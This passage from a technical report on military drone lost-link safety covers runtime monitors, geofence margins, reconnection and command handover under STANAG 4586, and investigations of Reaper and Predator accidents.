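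The last resort is flight termination, which cuts the engine or otherwise forces the aircraft down. The guide recommends keeping the operator's abort feature separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path, so that one fault can't disable both. In the language-model tests, the researchers tried a radio kill switch on both of their GPS-guided aircraft, but jamming that cuts the command link may also disable a radio switch. Designers could make loss of contact trigger termination, which is reasonable at a test range with houses beyond the fence. In combat, though, this would let an enemy bring down every drone within range of a jammer. A timer or a fence breach seems a better trigger there, although without a link the vehicle can't alert the operator before destroying itself, as the guide advises.

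### The monitor and its backup

Engineers can rarely verify complex autonomy in full, especially when it includes machine learning, so they add a monitor that checks the system as it runs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, Simplex, which has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. Simplex was originally meant for trying out new controllers safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the design separates capability from authority, because the advanced controller proposes actions but controls the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold. The simple controller need not be able to complete the mission, and on a drone it may only fly in circles.

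The monitor has to hand over while the backup can still succeed. Handing over at the limit itself is too late, since an aircraft that has reached its fence and is pointing outwards will cross it. One way to get the timing right comes from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their software starts from the aircraft's present state, simulates the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time ahead, and checks two conditions:

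1. The simulated path stays inside every limit.
2. The path ends in a state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe from then on.

Each check gives a number that is positive while its condition holds. The smaller of the two numbers is the safety margin, *m*, and the backup must have full control by the time *m* reaches zero.

The guarantee therefore depends on a backup that works from every state in which the monitor may call it, including steep banks, low speeds and low fuel. The backup turn that Singletary and colleagues use, for instance, assumes that the aircraft is upright. The monitor must also switch early enough to allow for sensing, calculation and the response of the controls. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the hard part of deriving a safe switching rule is describing the set of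 states from which the backup can recover. The monitor will interrupt safe flight if engineers define this set too narrowly, and switch too late if they define it too broadly.

The monitor may also hand control back to the autonomy, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows once the vehicle is safe and stable. Without an operator, this can become a loop in which the autonomy heads for the fence, the backup turns the drone away, and the autonomy resumes and heads for the same fence. Designers could cap the number of switches, much as Shankar and colleagues' drone goes home after a set number of link disruptions.

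Singletary and colleagues avoid an abrupt switch by mixing the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot or autonomy + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β*m*)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to noticeably affect the command. When β*m* is 3, the backup contributes about 5%. At 0.7 it contributes half, and at zero it has full control.

### How much room a geofence needs

Suppose an aircraft flies straight at its fence at 50 metres a second, and its backup is a level turn at a 30-degree bank. The radius of the turn is

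*R* = *V*² ÷ (*g* tan φ) = 2,500 ÷ (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 440 metres

The aircraft gets one turn radius closer to the fence before it is flying parallel to the boundary. If detecting the problem and rolling into the turn take two seconds, it first covers another 100 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 540 metres from the fence, even in still air with perfect navigation.

A wind of 10 metres a second towards the fence raises the closing speed to 60 metres a second, so the aircraft covers 120 metres during the reaction time. It then has to turn beyond parallel to the fence, to about 102 degrees, before it stops moving outwards. This takes about 16 seconds and brings it another 590 metres closer, for a total of about 710 metres. Navigation error adds to this. If the aircraft has lost its satellite signal and its position estimate drifts by a metre a second, five minutes of flight add 300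 metres, and the margin grows to about a kilometre.

Speed matters most, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. At 100 metres a second the turn alone takes nearly 1.8 km. A 60-degree bank at the original speed would cut the radius to about 150 metres, but the wings would have to carry twice the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that meets the fence at a 30-degree angle needs only about 110 metres for the same reaction and turn, so a fixed 540-metre strip along every boundary would waste a lot of usable airspace. A monitor that simulates the turn from the current heading can let the aircraft fly much closer to the fence.

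The turn can also take the drone across the far side of the area. Turning around needs a width of two turning radii, about 880 metres, so a drone in an 800-metre-wide corridor has no room for this backup anywhere and needs a different one.

A backup that has to calculate a route first needs even more room. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes a planner that finds a landing path for a light aircraft with a failed engine while keeping it away from busy air traffic. When the planner accounted only for risks in the air, it took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second would travel 145 metres in that time, and a monitor would have to leave more room than that to allow for the slowest plan. The planner also assumes that a landing site is within reach and that the wind is steady and known.

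### What proofs, simulations and flights have shown

A proof can cover every state in a model at once, which no number of flights can do. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) contains one for a fixed-wing aircraft whose backup is to fly in level circles. If the centre of the circle lies at least one radius plus a buffer inside the fence, the aircraft never leaves. (On a real drone, "never" means until the fuel runs out.)

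Singletary and colleagues prove that their mixed commands also keep an aircraft within its limits. The proof applies to a real aircraft only as far as the aircraft behaves like their model, which treats it as a single point, simplifies the delay in its controls and ignores wind. A useful standard for this kind of argument, from Shankar and colleagues, is how easily a sceptical reviewer can find any flaw by examining the individual steps.

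Engineers can use simulation to look for cases that a model leaves out. Search software can vary the wind, the heading and the moment of link loss, score each run by how close the aircraft came to the fence, and then try more runs like the worst ones. With the 540-metre margin calculated above, such a search would soon find the wind that carries the aircraft 170 metres past the fence, but it can't find a hazard missing from the simulator.

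Simulation also reveals behaviour that is safe but unpleasant. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, a controller that mixed the two commands kept the simulated aircraft inside its fence but oscillated between them, rocking the aircraft from side to side.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their monitor with the US Air Force's test pilot school at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They installed it on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy. A pilot on board stood in for the faulty controller and tried to break the limits in 14 scenarios over five flights. In one scenario, the pilot flew straight at a geofence. The monitor banked the jet until it was flying along the boundary, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the fence without success. In another, the pilot tried to breach a geofence, an altitude floor and a g-force limit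 several times in ten minutes.

The jet stayed within the fence and altitude limits throughout, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls were more complicated than the model's. Near the altitude limits, it also bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The researchers could have damped this motion by giving the backup more authority, but they preferred to leave the pilot some control. There is less reason to limit the backup's authority on an uncrewed aircraft with no link.

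A determined pilot is a fair stand-in for bad autonomy, and these are good results for the first flights of such a controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. But they are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the scenarios counted as independent trials, 14 successes out of 14 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of nearly one in five. The scenarios covered only limits on load, height and position, and none involved a lost link or false navigation data. The pilot could also take over, and did so at the end of one test.

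Test results like these also go out of date. Under the Department of Defense's directive, testers must look for new operating states whenever a fielded weapon's software changes. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Adding one permission to a fallback mode could be enough to require that test.

### Where a working monitor still fails

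A monitor can work as designed and still fail to keep a drone inside its boundary if it uses the same wrong position as the autonomy. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports a simulated square fence defined by four GPS coordinates. The software correctly classified one drone as inside the fence and one as outside, but its test for a breach assumes the drone's coordinates are correct. If an enemy's false satellite signals shifted a drone's estimated position inwards by two metres a second, after five minutes the drone would be 600 metres closer to the fence than its software calculated, which is more than the 540-metre margin.

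Running the monitor on a second computer doesn't help if both computers use the same estimate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the general point that duplicated systems remain vulnerable to faults they share, and that different algorithms or sensors reduce the risk. A monitor could compare the satellite position with sensors that measure the vehicle's own motion, and switch to the backup if they disagree. The backup would then have to work without a trusted position. A drone that simply circles in a wind of 10 metres a second drifts 600 metres a minute, so it may still cross the fence within a minute or so. Landing or flight termination may be the only options left. A fair test would feed the same false position to the autonomy and the monitor, and score the flight with the test range's tracking, because the drone's log will show no breach.

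Other limits cannot be defined geometrically. A program can check whether a point lies inside a polygon, but the rule "attack only valid targets" depends on what an object is, who is near it and whether its crew has just surrendered. To check that rule, the monitor would need to interpret images, probably with the same kind of learned software it is supposed to check. Designers can substitute limits that are easy to check, such as an area, a deadline and a list of approved targets, but a system that obeyed all three could still attack an approved truck after medics had started treating casualties beside it.

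As a partial remedy, the Department of Defense's guide proposes rejecting any classification outside set confidence bounds and passing the decision to a person. When the link is lost, no one can make that decision, so the system must hold fire if it rejects a classification. This doesn't prevent mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, and the guide warns that learned models can fail when conditions differ from their training data. Locking the weapon when the link is lost is much easier to verify than this safeguard.

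The backup can also be the wrong response when an enemy is nearby. The proofs define safety by position, height and speed, so a drone circling inside its fence counts as safe even within range of an air-defence battery. The guide mentions an uncrewed boat that entered its preset safe state after its steering cable snapped, then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. That is a nuisance on a quiet sea, but off a hostile coast the boat would be easy to hit or capture. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch could have stopped the boat, but such a switch would not help after a lost link.

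Planners can mark known threats as no-go areas, which the monitor will treat like any other fence. They can't do this for an enemy battery that has moved since it was last located, and with enough threats on the map, no backup manoeuvre may be safe from every state the vehicle could be in. The directive requires weapons to work as expected against enemies who adapt, so a realistic test needs an opposing team that knows the backup manoeuvre and tries to exploit it. If the team succeeds, the commander has to choose before launch between a backup that may lose the vehicle and a mission that continues with nobody able to stop it.

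## Taking back control when the link returns

When the link returns, the operator can stop or redirect the vehicle again. But the operator and the vehicle were working from different information during the outage, which makes reconnection itself a hazard. When the Reaper that took off again in 2023 regained its link, control passed to a pilot whose throttle lever was still at idle.

When the link returns, the operator's display may still show the position, mode and plan from before the loss. Commands sent before the loss may still be queued and arrive late. The vehicle may have changed its route, and if another station took over, two crews may each think they are flying it. These conditions can lead to mode confusion, an operator's false belief about which mode the vehicle is in or who controls it. Operators have trouble noticing their own mode confusion because a frozen display can look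 much like that of a vehicle in steady flight.

### From fallback mode to a person in control

A sound handover keeps the vehicle in its fallback mode until the operator knows what it is doing:

1. The vehicle and the station authenticate each other and check that messages get through in both directions.
2. The vehicle sends its position, fuel, mode and current plan, and identifies the station whose commands it accepts. Until this arrives, the station marks everything on the display as old.
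3. The station shows the operator what changed during the outage, such as a new route or a task that the vehicle dropped.
4. The vehicle rejects stale commands, meaning those that are too old or that belong to a plan it no longer follows. This check has to run from the first second of contact, because queued commands may arrive before anything else.
5. The operator explicitly accepts control. Before allowing this, the station checks that the throttle lever and other controls match what the vehicle is doing.
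6. The vehicle leaves its fallback mode and reports the new mode. Only then does the station show the operator as in control.

An enemy who can't forge a command may still record a genuine one and transmit it again later, and it will pass an identity check. To reject old commands, the vehicle also needs a timestamp or a counter that never repeats, and the authentication has to cover it.

In the last step, the vehicle's report of its new mode can get lost, leaving the vehicle ready for orders from an operator who thinks it is still operating on its own. No design can fully remove this weakness, and requiring the station to acknowledge the report doesn't solve it, because the acknowledgement can get lost too. In practice, the vehicle can limit the problem by continuing to follow its plan after the switch and returning to fallback mode if nothing from the operator arrives within, say, ten seconds.

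### How the NATO standard divides control

Allied forces often want one country's control station to operate another country's drone. NATO's standard for this, STANAG 4586, defines the messages that pass between stations and aircraft and sets rules for who may control what. At level 2, a station receives sensor data directly from the drone. At level 3, it also controls a camera or other payload. At level 4, it flies the aircraft except during launch and recovery, and at level 5 it handles those as well. Levels 4 and 5 don't include control of the payload, so one station can fly a drone while another points its camera. A test therefore has to check each function separately.

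Under the standard's third edition, a station flying a drone keeps control until it disconnects, gives up control, or is overridden by another station. The aircraft rejects an ordinary request for control from a second station. A station that controls only the payload must also give up that control if the station flying the aircraft requests it.

These rules are clear while every link works. In an outage, the outcome depends largely on whether the aircraft treats a lost link as a broken connection. One station's override can't displace a station that is already asserting its own. If the overriding station lost its link and the aircraft treated the connection as intact, nobody else could take over. If the aircraft treated the connection as broken, a second station could take control without the first crew knowing. Stations may listen to the aircraft's replies to learn who is in charge, but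 the first crew couldn't hear them without a link. Testers should try both cases on the actual vehicle.

A fourth edition of STANAG 4586 followed in April 2017. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Application of STANAG-4586 Ed. 4 based Standardization for Up-to-Dated Interoperability*, explain that two crews previously needed a separate voice line to coordinate before, during and after a handover. The new edition has dedicated messages for requesting and granting a handover, which the aircraft relays between the stations. Kim and colleagues, who work for the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, argue that this makes errors much less likely, but they give no measurements. The relay also requires both stations to be in contact with the aircraft, so crews recovering from a lost link would be wise to keep the voice line.

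The fourth edition also added a lost-link delay timer, which prevents another station from taking control for a set period while the aircraft is doing something critical. Kim and colleagues give the example of a drone that has fired a guided weapon and must keep its laser on the target. However, the timer also blocks a second crew that might have a good reason to intervene.

The third edition offers only partial protection against stale commands. It recommends a timestamp in every message but doesn't require one, and without one the receiver treats messages as having been sent in the order they arrived. The message header has a sequence number field, but it is unused and always contains −1. Steering commands have a one-second delay limit, but this covers only the time between the operator's input and the control station's output, not time spent waiting for a radio link. Receivers must also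 check for values outside the permitted range, but this won't catch a stale waypoint, because its coordinates are within that range.

The standard is more helpful for showing what changed. The aircraft can send its route back to the station, and one of its messages names the flight plan it is executing. When conditions change, aircraft that support the standard's autonomy messages must also report which planned activities will no longer happen and which will now happen after all. A report sent during an outage won't reach the station, so the aircraft has to send it again on reconnection.

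### Forty minutes out of contact

Suppose a surveillance drone is programmed to continue its mission if it loses its link. Just before the link fails, the operator sends a command to fly to waypoint 7, and the command gets stuck in a queue at a relay station.

| Time | Drone | Operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Just before minute 0 | Following plan 3 | Plan 3; operator sends "go to waypoint 7" |
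| Minute 0 | Loses its link and continues plan 3 | Frozen |
| Minute 12 | Detects a storm ahead and switches to plan 4 | Still shows plan 3 |
| Minute 40 | Regains its link; the queued command arrives | Shows plan 3 until new data arrives |

At minute 40 the drone is 30 minutes from home and has fuel for 50 more. It must land with 10 minutes in reserve, so it has 10 minutes to spare.

Without timestamps or plan version numbers, the drone treats the old command as the latest one. Under the NATO standard, an aircraft starts its manoeuvre as soon as it receives a steering command, so the drone turns towards waypoint 7. If the command contains coordinates, the drone heads for the old location, perhaps through the storm. If it contains only the number 7, the drone heads for waypoint 7 in plan 4, a place the operator never chose.

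Suppose this point is eight minutes away, in the opposite direction from home. The drone has 10 minutes to spare for the way out and back, so it must turn round within five. The operator sees a turn that nobody seems to have ordered and may assume the drone is still in fallback mode and avoiding something. Leaving it alone would then seem sensible, and the operator could easily let the five minutes pass.

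If the command carries a timestamp and the drone has an age limit of, say, ten seconds, the drone rejects the command because it is 40 minutes old. The drone should tell the operator that it rejected the command, since the operator may still want it to go there. The check works only if the drone's and the operator's clocks agree. The NATO standard lists clock synchronization among the tasks before a flight but leaves the details to be set for each type of vehicle. As with time limits on permissions, the drone's clock must be one that false GPS signals can't reset.

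A timestamp doesn't help if the operator sends a new command based on an old display. Five seconds after reconnection, the operator may still be looking at plan 3, which is outdated, and may repeat an order because the first one was never acknowledged. The repeated order has a new timestamp, so it passes the age check. If each command also carries the version number of the plan it refers to, the drone can detect that the order belongs to plan 3 and reject it.

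| Command | No checks | Timestamp only | Plan version only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent before the loss; drone has since replanned | Obeyed | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sent before the loss; plan unchanged | Obeyed | Rejected | Obeyed | Rejected |
| Sent after reconnection, based on the old plan | Obeyed | Obeyed | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sent after reconnection, based on the current plan | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |

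Some commands should never expire. If the last message an operator sent before losing contact was an order not to attack, the vehicle should obey it no matter how late it arrives. Designers can let permissions expire but keep a withdrawal of permission in force until a person grants permission again.

### Flights that included recovery

In the summer of 2018, a team working for NASA deliberately cut and restored the link to an aircraft near Griffiss International Airport in New York State. Swieringa, Young and colleagues describe the trials in *UAS Concept of Operations and Vehicle Technologies Demonstration*. The aircraft, Centaur, is a converted light aeroplane with a robotic system that works its controls, so it can fly with or without a pilot on board. A remote pilot controlled it from the airport's operations centre, and a safety pilot sat in the cockpit.

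In the recovery trial, the team cut the link while Centaur was on its way to the airport. The aircraft flew directly to a preset holding point and began to circle. A synthetic voice on the air traffic radio gave the aircraft's position, height and intentions, and said it had lost its link. The link returned within the first four minutes of the hold, and Centaur continued its descent.

This was about as easy as a recovery can be, because the aircraft was circling at a point everyone knew and its plan had not changed. In a companion trial without recovery, the hold lasted nine minutes, and Centaur announced its approach five minutes before leaving. In the recovery trial, the link therefore came back before that announcement was due. Restoring the link as the aircraft left the hold, or just above the runway, would have been a harder test.

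Centaur did change its route in another trial, when an engineer on board placed a simulated storm in its path while the link was down. The aircraft planned a detour, announced a 20-degree left turn, and made another announcement when it was clear of the storm and heading for the holding point. Swieringa and colleagues point out that announcements become much more useful in such a case because neither the remote pilot nor the controllers know the route. But the team did not test a detour together with a recovery of the link, as happens in the 40-minute example.

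The team also tested a way to give Centaur an order while the link was down. A controller in the tower told it by radio to abandon its landing, and speech-recognition software on board was meant to pick up the phrase. This failed in two of three attempts, partly because of noise and varying phrasing. Anyone with a suitable radio could have given the same order, so a backup route for commands needs authentication as much as the main link does. Swieringa and colleagues suggest accepting such commands only when the link is down and the aircraft is near the airport, but they doubt that this would be enough.

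These demonstrations used immature technology, and the safety pilot often had to carry out the new software's instructions by hand. Swieringa and colleagues do not report how long the remote pilot took to regain control or understand the situation.

In a more recent test, in September 2026, operators in Texas took control of an uncrewed UH-72 helicopter from more than 20 km away, ordered several autonomous manoeuvres, and handed it back to the main station. The account comes from a company press release, Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). Because the handover was planned, the test is evidence that control can be transferred between stations, but not that a crew could take over safely after an outage.

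### What people do after a gap

The closest experiments with operators are about interruptions. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings gave people supervising a team in a simulated drone operation an interactive timeline of past events on a side display. The timeline helped people recover from interruptions faster and more accurately, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

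The form of the aid seems to matter. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) describes a comparison of two replay tools. One let users click on a past event to see the map as it was at that moment, and the other played back a period at high speed. Replay helped, particularly when users had missed complex changes, and clicking on single events worked especially well.

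These results support showing an operator what changed instead of just refreshing the map. But a lost link is harder to recover from than an interruption. The control station keeps recording when a supervisor is called away, but when a link fails, only the vehicle has a record of what happened, which it must store and then send over a link that may still be weak. Studying a replay also takes time, which an operator may not have if the vehicle is about to land.

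The simulation by Fern and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because it measured air traffic controllers, not drone operators. But its training sessions are worth copying. The controllers were told what drones generally do after losing a link, but not that emergencies would occur in the experiment. An operator who knows the link will return at minute 40 will watch for it, so the measured takeover time will probably be too short.

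### What testers should measure

The most useful measure is probably the time to correct understanding. It starts when the first new data reaches the station and ends when the operator can correctly state the vehicle's mode, who controls it, which plan it is following and what it will do next. A tester can blank the screen at intervals and ask the operator for these facts. In the 40-minute example, an operator without protection from stale commands has less than five minutes to understand the situation and turn the drone around. Testers should report the slowest times as well as the average, since one slow operator could lose the aircraft.

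Testers should also count wrong commands, those that don't suit the vehicle's actual state. The count should include commands the vehicle rejected, because they reveal confusion even when they do no harm. Some wrong commands are slips by operators who knew the mode, so testers need to ask what the operator was trying to do. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one reconnection in a hundred leads to a wrong command takes about 300 independent reconnections with no wrong commands.

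Disagreement between the displayed and actual mode is easier to measure. The vehicle logs its actual mode and the station logs the displayed mode, both against a common clock, and the tester adds up the seconds when the two differ. This needs no human subjects, so engineers can run thousands of simulated reconnections and drop a different message in each. This measurement won't detect an operator who misreads a correct display, so the questions are still necessary.

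Workload questionnaires are a poor substitute for any of these. In the experiment by Fern and colleagues, average workload ratings ranged only from 3.64 to 4.02 on a seven-point scale, and the highest came from the runs with no emergency. An operator who is wrong about the vehicle's mode may also feel comfortable.

### Automatic return or return on request

Designers disagree about whether the vehicle should leave its fallback mode by itself, as Shankar and colleagues' drone does, or wait for the operator, as an ArduPilot multicopter does.

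The main argument for returning control to the operator automatically is speed. Under jamming, a link may work only for moments at a time. In the 2016 Predator accident, both links came back for about five seconds, too short a time for an operator to read a list of changes and accept control. A vehicle approaching a blocked runway may need an order immediately, and one person supervising ten drones can't take back control of them all at once after a shared outage.

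But the same accident is also a strong argument for return on request. If the Predator had required the crew's explicit acceptance before obeying the second workstation, it would probably have stayed on its emergency route, because the crew had no time to accept. Automatic return is also worse on an intermittent link, where control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

The risk depends on whether the vehicle resumes a stored mission or obeys live controls when the link returns. Shankar and colleagues' drone resumes a mission stored on board, so a misplaced throttle lever has no effect on it. Obeying live controls immediately is much more dangerous, and the case for requiring explicit acceptance seems stronger there. A vehicle could still obey a few simple orders immediately, such as abandoning a landing or stopping an attack, if they pass the checks for identity and age. After the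 link returns, a person should have to renew any permission to use weapons.

The fourth edition of STANAG 4586 has messages that a vehicle could use to propose resuming its mission after it reconnects. As Kim and colleagues describe them, the aircraft proposes an action, such as a turn to avoid a collision, and the operator can ask for details before accepting or rejecting it. If nobody answered a proposal to resume, the vehicle would stay in fallback mode, so a distracted operator could lose a mission even though the link was working.

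## What lost-link accidents of military drones show

An accident investigation can show which part of a drone's response to a lost link failed, if enough evidence survives. Detection may have failed, so the crew or software kept relying on a link that no longer worked properly. The stored contingency plan may have been wrong for the situation. The aircraft may have failed to carry out a sound plan, or the crew may have been unable to regain control. Each of these faults needs a different test.

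### The Reaper that a fighter shot down

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper lost control of the drone during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Security Management's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains that the crew could not connect to it or send it commands. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area.

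After a drone's crew lost control of it, an F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile at it. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. Air Force spokesman Frank Hartnett told the magazine that the order came only after the crew had tried every way to regain control.

Accounts of the Reaper's last minutes differ. Security Management reported that the missile made it crash into a mountainside. A year later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) relayed a New York Times report based on leaked Pentagon documents. In that version, the missile knocked out the engine as the Reaper neared Tajikistan, and the operator regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered it into the mountain.

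The Air Force promised an investigation, and none of these accounts gives a cause. The aircraft held a steady course, so its power supply and flight controls were probably working. If the leaked version is right, its receiver still worked, at least at the end. That leaves three main possibilities: the software never treated the link as lost, the stored plan led north, or the aircraft failed to switch to a correct plan.

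A tester could look for all three by loading a Reaper exactly as for a combat mission, cutting the command link in flight and seeing whether it turned for home. The published accounts mention no such test. Even if the aircraft did turn for home, the test could miss a fault that appears only occasionally. In 2009, the only backup anyone described was a fighter that happened to be within reach.

### A working aircraft with the wrong plan

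The loss of a Reaper on 6 May 2017 shows how an aircraft in working order can fly away from its base. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-9A, T/N 12-4175* reconstructs the accident almost minute by minute.

A distant crew had flown the mission by satellite and handed the aircraft to a second crew at an airfield for landing. Each crew had its own stored contingency plan, which the Air Force calls an emergency mission. The landing pilot sent the landing crew's plan to the aircraft, and the display briefly showed a message confirming only that the station was transmitting it. The aircraft never received the plan, and the pilot did not use two later opportunities to resend it.

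The pilot also switched off the aircraft's satellite modem. Landing crews often did this early so that the distant crew could move on to other work. About 20 minutes later, while another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power during its taxi checks, the landing crew's screens filled with static. The crew had lost the return link when the aircraft was three or four nautical miles away.

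Within about a minute they deliberately cut the command link, as their procedure required, so that the aircraft would begin its emergency mission. It did, but it followed the distant crew's plan, which still contained the waypoints the aircraft had already passed. Leaving them in was also common practice. The Reaper therefore climbed away from the airfield and headed back towards the mission area with its landing gear down.

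Nobody could regain control of the Reaper. The first waypoints in the old plan kept its line-of-sight transmitters off, and the distant crew could not reach it by satellite because the modem had no power. Another Reaper followed it with a camera for part of the flight. The lost aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the return link failed, a loss of about $10.3 million.

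The investigating officer named the interference and the failed transfer of the plan as causes, and the two crews' habits as contributing factors. Detection and execution both worked. The crew followed the correct procedure for a lost return link, but that procedure set the aircraft on the wrong route.

The manufacturer, General Atomics, found in the data logs that the crew had changed the plan's entry point to waypoint one without uploading a new plan. The crew meant waypoint one in their own plan, but the aircraft still held the old plan, in which waypoint one was far away. A test could reproduce this by blocking the upload after a handover, letting the crew carry on, and then cutting the link. A simpler safeguard is for the aircraft to send back the plan it holds so the station can compare it with the crew's. The investigators mentioned neither such a test nor an automatic comparison in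 their findings.

This accident doesn't explain the one in 2009, though it does make a bad stored plan a more credible explanation.

### Predators that went silent

The Predator losses look different from either Reaper accident. In several, the aircraft stopped transmitting, and nothing suggests that it ever started its emergency mission.

The U.S. Air Force lost two Predator drones within a month of each other in 2009, both after their return links were lost. The first, which was carrying a Hellfire missile, lost its link on 20 April. Searchers recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) attributes the crash to a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely a short circuit in the 28-volt power lines. The damage was too severe for investigators to locate the short more exactly.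 The second Predator lost its return link on 13 May and was not found. Investigators ruled out weather, icing, crew performance, lack of fuel and maintenance discrepancies but could not determine the cause, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009).

The loss of 10 July 2011 is the best documented of those without wreckage. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-1B T/N 06-3174, Jalabad, Afghanistan*, the crew's displays froze about 19 hours into a Predator's surveillance flight. Until then the satellite signal had been normal and the aircraft had responded to commands. The crew worked through the checklist for a lost satellite link. Three minutes after the displays froze, they asked air traffic controllers to find the aircraft on radar, but the controllers couldn't.

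The Predator had been circling about 20 nautical miles from its base, close enough for a crew there to try the line-of-sight radio, but that also failed. The aircraft should have followed its emergency mission to a set point and waited there for a link, but it never began that route. The investigators ruled out weather, the ground station, the crew, maintenance and a navigation unit that had failed earlier in the flight.

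General Atomics concluded that one catastrophic failure had most likely both stopped the aircraft's transmissions and kept it from flying its emergency mission, since losing either function alone should have left the other working. The company named several parts whose failure could have done this, including two circuit boards in the primary control module (a central part of the flight controls) and the module's power cable. Investigators did not have the wreckage, so they could not confirm that any of these parts had failed.

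Investigators were able to examine the wreck of a Predator that crashed six years later, on 21 August 2017, without attempting its emergency mission. Its primary control module was faulty, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 02-3100*. Technicians had fitted the module six days before the crash because the previous one malfunctioned in routine checks. The replacement passed its own checks and worked for about 90 minutes of the crew's mission before it failed. After the crash, it behaved inconsistently in bench tests. This shows that the type of failure General Atomics had proposed can happen, but it doesn't prove what happened in 2011.

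Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013) reported that a Predator went down in September 2012 shortly after its satellite link failed, possibly because it had lost all power. U.S. Air Force investigators found that a fuel leak on another drone caught fire in June 2015 and damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls, so the aircraft could not fly its lost-link route. On 4 September 2017, a new crew lost the link to an MQ-1B within a minute of sitting down. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 05-03143* says that neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could find the aircraft with certainty, either where it vanished or along its emergency route.

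| Predator lost on | Main physical or recorded evidence | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2009 | Wreckage | Electrical failure, probably a short circuit |
| 13 May 2009 | No wreckage | Undetermined |
| 10 July 2011 | No wreckage; normal data until the link failed | Undetermined |
| 18 September 2012 | Limited wreckage | Undetermined; possibly a loss of power |
| 22 June 2015 | Transmitted data showing a rapid fall in fuel pressure | Fuel leak and fire |
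| 21 August 2017 | Wreckage | Failed control module |
| 4 September 2017 | No wreckage; no malfunction in the station's data | Unknown |

In all three cases with an established cause, the failure that cut the link also disabled the aircraft. The usual lost-link test, switching off a transmitter, would not have revealed the fault in these Predators. A tester would have to cut power to the control module, or make it fail, and check whether anything independent of it could still fly the aircraft or at least report its position. The August 2017 module had passed an ordinary check after installation, so finding such an intermittent fault would probably take a longer test with vibration and temperature changes.

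The verdicts are also harder to compare because the standard of proof changed. In 2011 the investigating officer needed "clear and convincing" evidence to name a cause. By 2017 the standard was a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Under the later standard, the 2011 investigation might have accepted General Atomics's explanation. Even with the lower standard, the official cause of the September 2017 loss only describes what happened. It is a lost link followed by an inability to re-establish it "for unknown reasons".

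### Links that carried bad information

A drone can also crash while its link is still carrying messages. On 2 February 2016, a Predator was returning to base with a weak turbocharger when its video and flight data began to degrade. The crew kept sending commands based on displays they could no longer trust, and the aircraft yawed and rolled to the left, entered a spin and crashed. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* attributes the accident to the crew not carrying out the checklist for losing a usable return link, and adds that the turbocharger problem distracted them.

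People failed to detect the problem, and cutting the link cleanly in a test would not reproduce that failure. Testers could instead gradually degrade the picture in a simulator while the crew deals with an engine problem, and record when the crew stops trusting its displays. Air Combat Command's summary doesn't indicate whether anyone had tried this.

On 10 April 2019, a Reaper over Afghanistan received false commands through its command link. A loose metal washer had caused a short circuit in the ground station's control console, according to Aviation Safety Network's user-written summary of the official report. One false command closed the fuel valve, which stopped the engine. Others were for changes in pitch, roll and yaw, but these had no effect at first because the autopilot was holding its settings. The crew then switched those settings off, as the emergency checklist required. The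 false commands took effect, and the aircraft went out of control before the link failed permanently.

Heartbeats would not have helped, because the link was working. The investigators named both the console's design and limits in the software's fault logic as contributing factors. Engineers could test for this weakness by feeding contradictory signals into the ground station and checking whether it blocks them. The summary doesn't mention such a test.

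### Two aircraft that went the wrong way

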